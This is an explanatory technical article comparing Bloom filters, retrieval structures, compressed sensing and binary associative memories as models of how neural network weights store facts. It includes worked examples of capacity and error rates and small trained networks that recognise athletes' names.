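# Bloom filters, hashing and compressed sensing as models of how neural networks store facts in their weights

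## How Bloom filters, hash tables and compressed sensing work

A large language model is a neural network that acquires facts as it is trained to predict the next piece of a text. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it continues with "basketball" without consulting a database. The model stores its information about Jordan in its weights, the same numbers that hold everything else it learned, and people who study these models want to know how so much fits. Three ideas from computer science and signal processing often serve as explanations. A Bloom filter is a compact record of which items belong to a set. A hash table stores each item at an address computed from the item itself. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of mostly zero entries from a short summary. Each comes with theorems about its errors and the space it needs, so each can be tested as an account of a real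 network and may prove wrong.

### Facts, weights and activations

In this literature, a fact is an association from a subject and a relation to an answer. For example, the subject "Michael Jordan" and the relation "sport" lead to the answer "basketball". *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) uses the example of "George Washington" and "birth year", which lead to 1732.

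Neural networks can store far more facts than the simplest design, which uses one neuron for each fact. Nichani and colleagues proved that a layer with m neurons that reads and writes vectors of d numbers can store on the order of m × d facts, up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments with small trained networks, the number of facts stored grew as m × d divided by a logarithm. With 4,000 neurons and vectors of 1,000 numbers, m × d is 4 million, far more than the number of neurons. This raises the question of how a network stores a fact that has no neuron of its own.

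A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each token position. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which some papers call an FFN (feed-forward network), works on each position separately. It first multiplies the vector by a matrix to get m numbers, called neurons. It then applies a simple function to each neuron, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to d numbers.

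The entries of those matrices are the weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input and hold all the learned facts at once. Activations are the numbers the network computes for one input, namely the vectors in the residual stream and the outputs of the neurons. A question about Jordan's sport brings Jordan and "sport" into the activations, while Washington's birth year remains only in the weights. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, make the same distinction between two kinds of memory inside a transformer. The MLP layers hold a permanent memory, while attention builds a temporary one from the current text and discards it when the run ends.

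Researchers usually describe activations in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features are hard to define satisfactorily, but they take each one to correspond to a direction in the space of activations. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the use of such overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. It causes interference, which is the error in reading one item that comes from its overlap with others.

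Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Suppose one feature is present at strength 1, and each feature is read with a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a regular pentagon, it is 1 for the feature that is present, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the two on the far side. A ReLU removes the negative values, and with a suitable offset it removes the 0.31s too. This works as long as only one feature is present. When two are present, the stray values add up, so superposition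 works best for features that are rarely active.

"More features than neurons" and "more facts than neurons" are different claims, though discussions often confuse them. Features share the activations, where only a few are active at any moment, while facts share the weights permanently. A mechanism that explains one may therefore not explain the other.

### The Bloom filter

In 1970 Burton Bloom described a way to record a set in less memory than its members would take up, for programs that can tolerate occasional errors. His filter can only test whether an item belongs to the set. For example, it could record that "Michael Jordan plays basketball" is a stored statement, but it could not supply "basketball" when given only the name.

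A Bloom filter starts as an array of m bits, all 0, together with k hash functions. A hash function is a fixed rule that maps each item to a random-looking address in the array, so similar items get unrelated addresses. For example, "Michael Jordan" might go to bit 4,071 and "Michael Jordon" to bit 212. To insert an item, a program computes the item's k addresses and sets the bits there to 1. To query an item, it computes the same addresses and checks the bits. A single 0 proves that the item was never in the set. If all k bits are 1, the filter accepts the item as a member.

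A Bloom filter never rejects an item that is in the set (a false negative), because inserting an item sets its bits to 1 and no later step resets them to 0. This guarantee depends on never clearing a bit, so items cannot be deleted safely. The filter can accept an item that was never inserted (a false positive) if other items have together set all k of its bits to 1.

How often this happens follows from a short calculation. One hash of one item misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/m. After n items with k hashes each, the bit is still 0 with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very close to e^(−kn/m). A fraction 1 − e^(−kn/m) of the array is therefore 1, and a new item passes only if k random bits all turn out to be 1:

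p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) uses this form of the formula to test parts of a language model. The formula assumes that the k bits are independent, which is slightly inaccurate, but the error is small for large arrays.

When a filter with 10,000 bits and 7 hash functions stores 1,000 items, kn/m is 0.7, about half of the bits are 1, and the false positive rate p is 0.503 to the seventh power, or about 0.8%. With 2,000 items, three quarters of the bits are 1 and p is about 14%, 17 times higher. At 4,000 items p is about 64%, and it approaches 100% as more are added, but the filter never loses an item it already holds. The best number of hash functions is k = (m/n) ln 2, which is 6.9 for 1,000 items and 3.5 for 2,000. A filter designed for 2,000 items would therefore use three or four hash functions, which would lower p to about 9%.

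Hashing scatters similar keys, so a false positive need not resemble anything in the set. If the set contains "Michael Jordan", the misspelling "Michael Jordon" is no more likely to be a false positive than a string of random letters. A key that produces a false positive once will do so every time, until someone rebuilds the filter with different hash functions.

A Bloom filter saves memory by not storing the keys, and *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) uses a counting argument to find the minimum memory any such filter needs. Each possible state of the memory corresponds to one collection of accepted keys. To keep the false positive rate at ε, that collection can cover at most a fraction ε of all possible keys. A random set of n keys falls inside a given collection with probability about ε^n, so the filter needs about (1/ε)^n different collections to accommodate every set, and identifying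 one of them takes log2(1/ε) bits per key. A Bloom filter needs about 44% more than this minimum, and *ZOR filters* (2026) uses that figure for comparison. For a 1% false positive rate, the minimum is 6.6 bits per key and a Bloom filter takes 9.6, whether the keys are first names or whole paragraphs.

### Hash tables with and without their keys

A hash table also stores values. In an ordinary hash table, a hash function turns the key into an address, and the program writes both the key and its value there. If two keys get the same address, which is called a collision, the program detects this because the key in the slot differs from the one it is looking for. It then tries other slots according to a rule, such as moving to the next one, until it either finds the right value or establishes for certain that the key is absent. Storing the full keys takes memory, and Sanders (2021), in *Algorithm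 Engineering*, points out that many such tables become very slow or stop working when they are nearly full.

A hash table that stores one bit per entry instead of the keys is a Bloom filter with one hash function. Microsoft's *Bloom filters* gives the example of a spelling checker for a machine with 640K of memory. Its table takes 400K and has 3.2 million one-bit entries, each recording whether any correctly spelled word hashes to it. The checker accepts a misspelled word if it hashes to an entry in use, which happens about 3% of the time. Without keys to compare, the program can't detect the collision.

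Discarding the keys is riskier in a table that holds values, because if two stored keys share an address, one value overwrites the other and a stored fact becomes wrong. A retrieval structure avoids this problem. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) defines it as a structure that must return the right value for every stored key but, unlike an ordinary table, may return anything for any other key. The paper's example is a structure that separates girls' names from boys' names. It needs barely more than n bits for n names, and it still classifies a string that is nobody's name as one or the other. Sanders gives a similar example, a table of films rated from one to four stars, which takes about two bits per film however long the titles are.

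A Bloomier filter spreads each value over several cells. *Bloomier Filters* (Charles and Chellapilla, 2008) first describes a version for one-bit values. Two hash functions assign each key two cells in a table of bits, and the key's value is the sum of those cells, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Building the table means solving for bits that give every key its correct value. Suppose key A has cells 1 and 2 and the value 1, key B has cells 2 and 3 and the value 0, and key C has cells 3 and 4 and the value 1. If cell 1 is set to 0, then cell 2 must be 1 to give A its value, cell 3 must be 1 for B, and cell 4 must be 0 for C. Looking up any of the three keys now returns the correct value, though the table contains none of the keys and cells 2 and 3 are each used by two of them. A fourth key that was never stored might hash to cells 1 and 4. Looking it up would return 0, and nothing in the table marks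 that 0 as meaningless.

Such equations can be solved only if there are enough cells for the keys. For large tables in which each key uses three cells, Dietzfelbinger and Pagh give a threshold of about 0.89 keys per cell. A random choice of hash functions almost always works below this threshold and almost never works above it. A retrieval structure therefore returns the correct value for every stored key up to the threshold, whereas a Bloom filter gets gradually worse as it fills. For unknown keys, the retrieval structure returns arbitrary values no matter how full the table is.

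The Bloomier filter, introduced by Chazelle, Kilian and colleagues in *The Bloomier Filter*, is a retrieval structure that also detects most unknown keys. Its cells are wider than the values require, and each lookup mixes in a random number that depends on the key. The result for an unknown key is therefore random too, and it most likely matches no legal value, so the filter reports that the key is not stored. A small fraction of unknown keys produce a legal value by chance and get an arbitrary answer. In Charles and Chellapilla's version, with one-bit values and cells that hold a number from 0 to 255, that fraction is 2/256, or about 0.8%, and the check uses seven extra bits per cell. Rejecting unknown keys thus takes space beyond what the values need, about as much as a membership filter uses.

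### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing comes from signal processing and starts from a different problem. A vector x has n entries, of which only k are nonzero, and nobody knows which ones. (The letters have changed their meaning: n is now the length of the list, k the number of items present at one time and m the number of measurements.) In place of x one has the measurements

y = Ax

each of which is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with the weights in a matrix A. Since m is much smaller than n, infinitely many vectors fit the measurements. If the measurements are well chosen, though, only one of them is as sparse as x.

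Trying every possible set of k nonzero entries would take far too long. The classical shortcut picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which tends to have hardly any zeros. *Compressive sensing* (2008) describes the alternative of minimising the sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 norm, which a computer can do efficiently by linear programming. For example, suppose the only measurement is x1 + 2·x2 = 2. The sum of squares is smallest at (0.4, 0.8), where both entries are nonzero. The absolute values add up to 1.2 there but only 1 at (0, 1), so ℓ1 minimisation returns (0, 1). This is correct if the true vector was (0, 1), but the vector (2, 0) is just as sparse and fits the measurement equally well. If that was the true vector, the method returns the wrong answer, because one measurement is too few to distinguish the two.

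For suitable matrices, including random ones, on the order of k log(n/k) measurements are enough. Candès and Romberg (2006), in *Sparsity and Incoherence in Compressive Sampling*, proved a closely related result, in which exact recovery takes on the order of k log n randomly chosen samples. *Do log factors matter?* (2019) notes that any method robust to small disturbances in x needs at least on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. For a list of a million entries with ten of them nonzero, k log(n/k) is about 115, which must be multiplied by a constant to give the number of measurements. Making the list ten times longer adds only 23 to the 115, while doubling the number of nonzero entries nearly doubles it.

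In the analogy with neural networks, x has one entry for each feature the network can represent, and y holds the activations. The columns of A are then the feature directions, and superposition resembles a compressed list of the few features in the current input. Facts in the weights fit this model less easily, because they are all present at once and there is no short list of nonzero entries to find. A second difficulty is the decoder, which recovers the items from the compressed form. *Quantization of compressive samples with stable and robust recovery* (2015) describes the usual decoders as nonlinear procedures based on convex optimisation or greedy search. A network layer has only one matrix multiplication and one simple function like ReLU, so it may recover much less than the sparse-recovery theorems allow.

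### A weight matrix as a memory

For facts in the weights there is an older description, which *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces to a paper by Teuvo Kohonen of 1972. Each association is a pair of vectors: a key k_i that asks for the fact, and a value v_i that answers it. (With a subscript, k is a vector and has nothing to do with the counts above.) The outer product v_i k_i^T is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v_i times the b-th number of k_i. Adding these up over all the pairs gives a single weight matrix:

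W = Σ v_i k_i^T

Reading means multiplying by a key. If all keys have length 1, the result for key k_j is

W k_j = v_j + Σ_(i≠j) (k_i·k_j) v_i

The first term is the value being looked up. The sum is interference, because every other association adds its own value in proportion to the overlap between its key and the lookup key. If all the keys are orthogonal, they don't overlap and the lookup returns the exact value, but a d-dimensional space holds only d mutually orthogonal keys. With more than d keys, some must overlap, and the lookup returns a blend of several values, as *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) explains.

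Suppose the key for Michael Jordan's sport has an overlap of 0.3 with the key for Babe Ruth's and none with any other. The readout is then "basketball" plus 0.3 times "baseball". Overlap with another basketball player's key would do no harm, since it would only add more of "basketball". Errors in this memory come from similar keys, whereas hash functions are designed to map similar inputs to unrelated outputs.

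For N random keys in d dimensions, Zhong and colleagues calculate that the squared length of the interference is about N/d times that of the wanted value. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, that ratio is ten, so the readout is a poor copy of v_j. But a language model only has to pick one answer from a list, and it can choose the candidate whose vector has the largest dot product with the readout. Random interference is spread over all 1,000 dimensions, so little of it lies in the direction of any particular wrong candidate. In this example, the readout's dot product with a wrong candidate is typically about 0.1, compared with roughly 1 for the right answer.

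Nichani and colleagues proved this. A d × d matrix can store about d² associations, up to logarithmic factors, when the vectors are random and the readout picks the best match. Exact recall would limit it to d. The proof requires that no two keys share an answer, and without that condition the capacity of a linear memory may fall to d. This is a serious restriction for real facts, since thousands of athletes share the answer "basketball". The corresponding result for a transformer with an MLP layer is less restrictive. It requires at least as many neurons, up to logarithmic factors, as there are facts with the most common answer.

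An MLP layer can also work as a memory of this kind. Zhong and colleagues treat each neuron as one association, with its key in the first matrix and its value in the second. The ReLU cuts off negative overlaps, which halves the interference for random keys. On that reading, m neurons hold only m associations, which doesn't explain how a layer can store more facts than it has neurons. The construction by Nichani and colleagues avoids this limit by spreading each fact across many neurons. The first matrix is random, and each neuron's output vector is a mixture of all the answers, weighted by how the neuron's random vector overlaps with each key. The right answer appears only when the outputs of many neurons are added together. A retrieval structure also combines several cells to produce each answer, but its sum is exact.

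Training does not have to produce a plain sum of outer products. Kohonen also considered the matrix W that minimises the total squared error Σ |v_i − W k_i|². This matrix accounts for overlaps between keys, and *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) uses this version for layers of an image generator. Sparse keys can also reduce interference. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) contrasts the dense, overlapping keys of transformers with those of a memory that the language model Claude Opus 5.5 designed, where each key has about seven nonzero entries out of 3,368. These keys rarely overlap, which makes the memory similar to a hash table in that respect.

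### What each device predicts

These devices lead to different expectations on most points that researchers can test in a network. In the table, ε is the false positive rate and r is the number of bits in a value. For compressed sensing, the load is the number of features active at once, so that row concerns activations. The table includes the outer-product memory because most accounts of facts in weights give their predictions in that form.

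| Device | Kind of error | Growth of error with load | Which items get confused | Readout | Memory per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter | False positives, no false negatives | Smooth rise towards 100%, by (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k | Random ones, regardless of similarity | Check k bits; accept if all are 1 | About 1.44 log2(1/ε) bits |
| Hash table with keys | None | None; lookups slow down until the table is full | None | Go to the address, compare the key, return the value | Full key, value and some spare room |
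| Retrieval structure | Arbitrary value for an unknown key; stored keys always right | None for stored keys up to a threshold, then no valid table exists | An unknown key gets the value of no particular stored key | Combine a few cells, with no check | About r bits; log2(1/ε) more to refuse unknown keys |
| Compressed sensing | A wrong sparse vector when too many items are active | Exact recovery while k log(n/k) is small enough for m, no guarantee beyond | Features whose directions overlap | Optimisation over the whole vector | About log(n/k) measurements per active item |
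| Outer-product memory | Other values mixed into the answer; wrong answer when they outweigh it | Interference grows as N/d; best-match answers can hold up to about d² facts | Facts whose keys are similar and whose answers differ | One matrix multiplication, then the best match | About one weight per fact, up to logarithmic factors |

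## The binary weight matrix of 1969

The outer-product memory adds up all its associations in one weight matrix, and a weight can grow as more associations use it. If every weight is capped at 1, each weight is either 0 or 1, and the matrix works as a set of Bloom filters. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins described such a matrix in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969), thirteen months before Bloom published his filter. They wanted a model of memory in the brain. Some researchers had compared the brain to a hologram, a photographic plate that can record many images on top of one another. Willshaw and his colleagues proposed a device that is simpler than a hologram and retrieves patterns with less noise.

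### Storing and recalling pairs

Their associative net has input lines, output lines and a switch where each input crosses each output. Each switch is a weight that starts at 0 (off) and can be set to 1 (on). A pattern is a choice of a few active lines. To store an input pattern with an output pattern, one turns on every switch that joins an active input to an active output. Switches that are already on stay on. To recall the output pattern, one activates the same inputs again. Each output counts the active inputs that reach it through switches that are on, and fires only if that count equals the total number of active inputs.

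The paper gives an example with eight inputs, eight outputs and four pairs:

- inputs 1, 2, 3 with outputs 4, 6, 7
- inputs 2, 5, 8 with outputs 1, 5, 7
- inputs 2, 4, 6 with outputs 2, 3, 6
- inputs 1, 3, 7 with outputs 3, 4, 8

Storing the pairs turns on 32 of the 64 switches. Three of the input patterns then produce the right outputs, but the pattern of inputs 1, 2 and 3 produces outputs 3, 4, 6 and 7, and output 3 is wrong. Storing the third pair turned on the switch that connects input 2 to output 3, and storing the fourth pair turned on the switches that connect inputs 1 and 3 to it.

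This is a Bloom filter's false positive, and the correspondence holds for each output separately:

| Bloom filter | One output of the matrix |
|---|---|
| Array of m bits | The output's column of switches, one per input |
| Item | An input pattern |
| The item's k hash addresses | The active inputs of the pattern |
| Inserting sets k bits to 1 | Storing turns on the switches from the active inputs |
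| No step resets a bit | No step turns a switch off |
| Accept if all k bits are 1 | Fire if all active inputs reach the output |

Each column records the set of input patterns for which its output should fire. Recall checks the input pattern against all the columns at once and returns the outputs whose columns accept it. A correct output always fires, because storing the pair turned on every switch that output needs.

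### How full the matrix should be

Suppose there are N_x inputs and N_y outputs, with M_x active inputs and M_y active outputs in each pair, all chosen at random. One pair turns on a given switch with probability (M_x/N_x)(M_y/N_y). After R pairs, the fraction of switches that are on is therefore about

p = 1 − e^(−R·M_x·M_y/(N_x·N_y))

Here p is the fraction of switches that are on, whereas in the Bloom formula it was the false positive rate. An output outside the answer fires if all M_x switches connecting it to the active inputs are on, which happens with probability about p^(M_x). This is the Bloom formula again, with M_x as the number of hash functions. The expected number of wrong outputs in one recall is about (N_y − M_y)·p^(M_x).

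With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 10 active lines in each pattern, a pair uses 100 of the million switches. Half the switches are on after 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,900, pairs, and each wrong output then fires with probability 1/1,024. There are 990 wrong outputs, so each recall produces about one error on average. The matrix can hold several times more pairs than it has lines because each pair is stored across many switches that it shares with other pairs.

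| Pairs stored | Switches on | Right outputs that fire | Wrong outputs per recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 30% | 10 of 10 | 0.005 |
| 6,900 | 50% | 10 of 10 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| 14,000 | 75% | 10 of 10 | 58 |

Willshaw and colleagues took one wrong output per recall as the limit of accurate retrieval and asked how much information the matrix can hold at that point. The limit requires N_y·p^(M_x) = 1, so the number of active inputs must be M_x = log2(N_y)/log2(1/p). Naming one of N_y outputs takes log2(N_y) bits, so R pairs with M_y active outputs each hold roughly R·M_y·log2(N_y) bits. Substituting for R and M_x and dividing by the number of switches gives

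bits per weight = log2(1/p) · ln(1/(1 − p))

The first factor measures how much each active input helps to exclude wrong outputs. It falls as the matrix fills, because a switch that is on is weaker evidence in a fuller matrix. The second factor rises with p, because a fuller matrix has more stored in it. The product is the same for p and 1 − p, and it peaks at p = 1/2, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69. The peak is broad, and the product is still about 0.58 when a quarter or three quarters of the switches are on.

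A Bloom filter's efficiency is also ln 2, because it needs 44% more bits than the minimum, a factor of 1/ln 2. In the half-full matrix, each output has a false positive rate of 1/N_y. Each output in the example has to recognise about 69 input patterns with a column of 1,000 switches. A Bloom filter storing 69 items in 1,000 bits works best with 10 hash functions, which is also the number of active inputs.

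### Finite matrices and stricter standards

Palm (1980) calculated in *On associative memory* that a 100 × 100 matrix of one-bit elements can store more than 6,500 bits, or about 0.65 bits per weight, and that a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can store more than 688,000, or about 0.69 bits per weight. The example above holds less because the order of the active outputs carries no information. A choice of 10 outputs from 1,000 carries 78 bits, whereas listing them in order would take 100, and this lowers the total to about 0.54 bits per weight. The loss is smaller for patterns with fewer active outputs.

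A stricter standard of accuracy also reduces capacity. The matrix in the example can hold about 3,800 pairs if only one recall in a hundred may contain a wrong output, but about 2,600 if all the stored pairs must be recalled without error. In *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) show that the capacity of a version in which patterns are associated with themselves likewise depends on whether a typical pattern or every pattern must be free of errors. They also found that networks of tens of thousands of neurons fall well short of the capacity calculated for infinitely large ones.

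*Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971) reprints an early simulation, from a paper Willshaw wrote with Longuet-Higgins, that shows the steep rise in errors. The simulation used a relative of the net called the correlograph, with 256 inputs, 256 outputs and only 256 switches. The connection from input i to output j uses the switch numbered by the difference between i and j, so 256 connections share each switch. With five active lines per pattern, a recall produced an average of 0.25 wrong outputs after four pairs were stored, 1.4 after five, 3.3 after six and 7 after seven. Using the measured share of switches that were on, the formula gives 2.8 for five pairs and 8.8 for seven, so it overestimates the errors but reproduces their steep rise.

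These capacities require that few lines be active in each pattern. If half of the lines were active, three random pairs would turn on more than half of the weights in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Amari (1989) credits Palm with showing that sparse patterns drastically increase the capacity of a memory with weights of 0 and 1.

### Which patterns get confused

The formula assumes that input patterns are random, as hash addresses are, but the matrix uses whatever patterns it is given. Suppose two stored input patterns in the half-full example share nine of their ten active inputs. When the first is recalled, the nine shared inputs are connected to every output of the second, and the tenth is connected to about half of them. If the two output patterns have no lines in common, about five of the second pattern's outputs therefore fire in error. An output unrelated to either pattern fires about once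 in a thousand recalls. The mistake in the eight-line example arises partly from this kind of overlap, since inputs 1 and 3 belong to two of the stored patterns.

Each output line must also belong to roughly the same number of stored pairs. A line that belongs to a tenth of the 6,900 pairs has to respond to 690 input patterns instead of 69. Its column is then 99.9% full, and it fires for 99% of random input patterns. If one line stood for "basketball" and a tenth of the stored facts had that answer, it would fire in nearly every recall. A matrix for real facts would have to spread common answers over many lines or give them longer columns.

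In the half-full matrix, a stored pattern evokes ten or eleven outputs and a random new pattern evokes about one, so the number of active outputs shows whether a pattern is familiar. A retrieval structure, by contrast, returns some value for every key, even one that was never stored. *Space/time trade-offs in hash coding with allowable errors*, Bloom's paper of 1970, describes a follow-up test that can check the items the filter accepts and catch false positives, but the associative net has no second record to use for such a test.

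### Incomplete patterns and forgetting

Willshaw contrasted the net with a hash table, where each location holds part of only one message. Hash tables handle a slightly wrong address or a damaged location poorly. The net can tolerate both if its outputs fire at a lower count of active inputs, and his paper with Longuet-Higgins calculates how much capacity this loses for a million inputs and a million outputs. With complete input patterns of 20 active lines, the net can hold 1.7 billion pairs. If a random tenth of the active inputs may be missing, the patterns need 31 active lines, an output must fire when about 73% of them reach it, and the capacity falls to 370 million pairs. The information per weight falls to a third. False negatives also become possible, because too few inputs may happen to reach a correct output. A Bloom filter that accepted items with some bits missing would need a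 similar increase in space.

The storage rule only turns switches on, so a net that keeps learning will end with every switch on and be unable to recall anything, as Dubreuil and colleagues point out. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins considered turning off a few random switches whenever the net stores a new pair, so that the share of switches that are on stays constant. Old pairs then fade as new ones arrive. Dubreuil and colleagues analysed a rule of this type and found that it stores less information per weight than the original but lets the net learn indefinitely. Both rules lose the original's guarantee against false negatives.

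### Sets stored in a single vector

Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, found Bloom filters in another family of memories. A vector-symbolic architecture assigns each symbol a random vector with many entries and represents a set by combining the vectors of its members. In one version, each symbol's vector has k random entries equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. The vectors are added, and every sum above 1 becomes 1. If v is a list with a 1 for each symbol in the set, and the columns of a matrix B are the symbols' vectors, the result is

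x = min(1, Bv)

which is a Bloom filter. Without the cap it is a counting Bloom filter, x = Bv, and has the same form as the measurements in compressed sensing. The associative net also fits this description. Each pair contributes an outer product of zeros and ones, and the net is their sum with every entry capped at 1. Clarkson and colleagues left the pairing of sparse binary vectors aside, however, so their bounds for these memories concern sets of single symbols.

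They proved how long the vectors must be to answer different questions. To estimate how many symbols two sets share, one counts the positions where both filters contain a 1 and corrects for accidental matches. At a fixed accuracy, the required length grows with the number of symbols found only in the first set times the number found only in the second, plus the square of the number they share. A membership test needs much shorter vectors, with length proportional to the number of items for a fixed error rate. For vectors of +1 and −1 that are added together, the analysis uses results on sketching, the compression of long vectors into short ones that approximately preserve lengths and distances.

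The cap also makes the order of storage irrelevant, so a Bloom filter retains the first item as reliably as the last. Order matters under some other rules. Clarkson and colleagues considered adding vectors of +1 and −1 and rounding each entry back to +1 or −1 after every addition, with ties broken at random. After ten vectors, an entry of the result agrees with the first vector with a probability of 50.1%, barely better than chance.

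### What training changes

The match with the Bloom filter depends on on/off weights that never return to 0, sparse random patterns that use all the lines about equally, and outputs that fire only when every active input reaches them. A network trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce errors, usually meets none of these conditions. Its weights can take any value, including negative ones, and can fall as well as rise. It learns its own keys, which are often dense and similar for similar subjects. A language model also outputs the best match among its possible answers, even if some inputs don't support it.

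A 1970 review that Willshaw includes in his thesis draws a related contrast with the Adaline, a trainable unit from 1960. The Adaline raises its weights when it fails to fire for a pattern that should activate it, and lowers them when it fires wrongly. Adjustable weights can remove the mistake in the eight-line example, where output 3 should fire for inputs 2, 4, 6 and for inputs 1, 3, 7, but not for inputs 1, 2, 3. If the weights from inputs 1 and 3 fall to 0.5 and the weight from input 7 rises to 2, the two correct patterns still reach the threshold of 3, but the wrong one reaches only 2. If training lowered the first two weights without raising the third, inputs 1, 3 and 7 would also reach only 2, and output 3 would fail to fire for a stored pair, which is a false negative.

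## Two small networks trained to recognise sets

Researchers have examined what two networks learned when trained on membership tests. Both networks are small enough to inspect weight by weight. One had to distinguish the names of eight famous athletes from mixtures of those names. The other received several tokens blended into a single vector and had to spread its output probability evenly over exactly those tokens.

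### Six neurons for eight athletes

In the first experiment, the input is a first name and a last name, each from a list of eight. Of the 64 combinations, eight are the names of real athletes, such as "Babe Ruth", and the network should accept only those. The two researchers began by designing a solution by hand.

Their design has six neurons, each assigned four athletes. A neuron adds 1 if the first name belongs to one of its athletes and 1 if the last name does, then subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 if both names match and 0 otherwise. The first neuron's athletes are Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning and Lionel Messi. It fires for those four, but also for "Peyton Ruth" and the 11 other mixtures of their names.

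The network adds up the six neurons' outputs and accepts the pair if the total exceeds 2.5. Each athlete is on exactly three lists: Ruth on 1, 2 and 3, Manning on 1, 3 and 5, and Michael Jordan on 4, 5 and 6.

| Input | Neurons that fire | Total | Total minus 2.5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 0.5 | Famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | 2 | −0.5 | Not famous |
| Babe Jordan | None | 0 | −2.5 | Not famous |

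This resembles a Bloom filter with six bits and three hash functions. The first name marks three of the six neurons, and the network accepts the last name only if all three of its neurons are marked. One mark is weak evidence, because four athletes share each neuron, but three marks together are conclusive.

A real Bloom filter would pick the three addresses at random. There are only 20 ways to choose three neurons out of six, so the chance that at least two of the eight athletes would get the same three is about 80%. The network would then accept mixtures of those athletes' names. The hand-built design avoids this by giving each athlete a unique code. Neurons 1 to 3 encode a three-bit number, which is 111 for Ruth, 101 for Manning and 000 for Jordan, and neurons 4 to 6 encode the same number with 0s and 1s swapped. Any two athletes' numbers differ in at least one bit, so the athletes share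 at most two neurons, and a mixture of their names can't reach 2.5.

Of the 56 mixed pairs, 24 have a total of 2, 24 have a total of 1, and 8 have a total of 0. If noise disturbed the totals, the near misses with a total of 2 would be the first to turn into false positives.

With this numbering, n athletes need 2 log2(n) neurons. Four athletes need four neurons, which is no better than one neuron each, but 64 athletes need only 12. The six neurons could serve 20 athletes, because there are 20 ways to choose three neurons from six and any two of these sets share at most two neurons. With a twenty-first athlete, two athletes would have to share a code, so errors start at a definite limit, as in a retrieval structure.

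The design also assumes that no two athletes share a name. Suppose Michael Phelps replaced Peyton Manning and took over neurons 1, 3 and 5. "Michael" would then need connections to those neurons as well as to Jordan's 4, 5 and 6. The network would wrongly accept "Michael" with the last name of the athlete on lists 1, 5 and 6, because Michael's connections cover all three. This is an ordinary Bloom filter false positive, in which the codes of two stored last names together cover the code of a third.

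*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni and colleagues, 2024) shows that this kind of voting also works on a larger scale. In its theory, each neuron checks whether two inputs from a certain subset are active, and whether a particular pair is active can be read from a combination of neurons with bounded error. The number of neurons needed to cover all pairs of m inputs grows as m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 pairs and m^(2/3) is 100.

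A 2026 example in Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of language models, looks similar. Each candidate token's score is the sum of contributions directly from the current input, from attention and from the MLP layer. The token "E" doesn't get the largest contribution from any of the three, but it is the only token that gets a fairly large one from all of them.

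### What training found

The researchers then trained a six-neuron network on the same eight names, expecting it to have little room for any solution other than the hand-built design. A couple of the trained neurons counted in favour of famous pairs, as in that design. The others worked in twos and counted against mixed names, using a method the researchers had not anticipated.

In this subtractive method, each first name has a score, and the matching last name has the same score with the opposite sign. Suppose Babe has +1, Peyton +2 and Michael +3, so that Ruth has −1, Manning −2 and Jordan −3. The two scores of a real athlete cancel, and those of a mixed pair leave a remainder s. One neuron computes ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(−s), and any activity in either counts against the pair:

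- Peyton Manning: 2 − 2 = 0, so neither neuron fires and the network accepts the pair.
- Peyton Ruth: 2 − 1 = 1, so the first neuron fires and the network rejects it.
- Babe Jordan: 1 − 3 = −2, so the second neuron fires and the network rejects it.

These two neurons can do the task alone for any number of athletes, as long as no name belongs to more than one of them. The method fails for a set containing Michael Jordan, the sprinter Michael Johnson and Magic Johnson. All three full names cancel only if "Michael" and "Magic" have the same score, and then the made-up name "Magic Jordan" cancels too.

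The researchers also trained networks with only two neurons, using a variant of the ReLU that passes on a small fraction of each negative value. Training reached the subtractive solution reliably when the scores started out negative. From other starting points, it needed adjustments such as a more aggressive step-size schedule. Random noise of about 10% of each weight was enough to lower the accuracy. Further training restored the perfect solution, though this became harder with more noise.

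The subtractive method discards information that the additive method keeps. Every famous pair produces zero, so those two neurons don't distinguish Ruth from Manning. The additive neurons leave a different pattern for each athlete, which later layers could use to look up other facts, such as the athlete's sport, as the language model Pythia 2.8B must do. The researchers therefore expect the additive method to occur in practice too, but they have not yet found a trained network that uses it alone.

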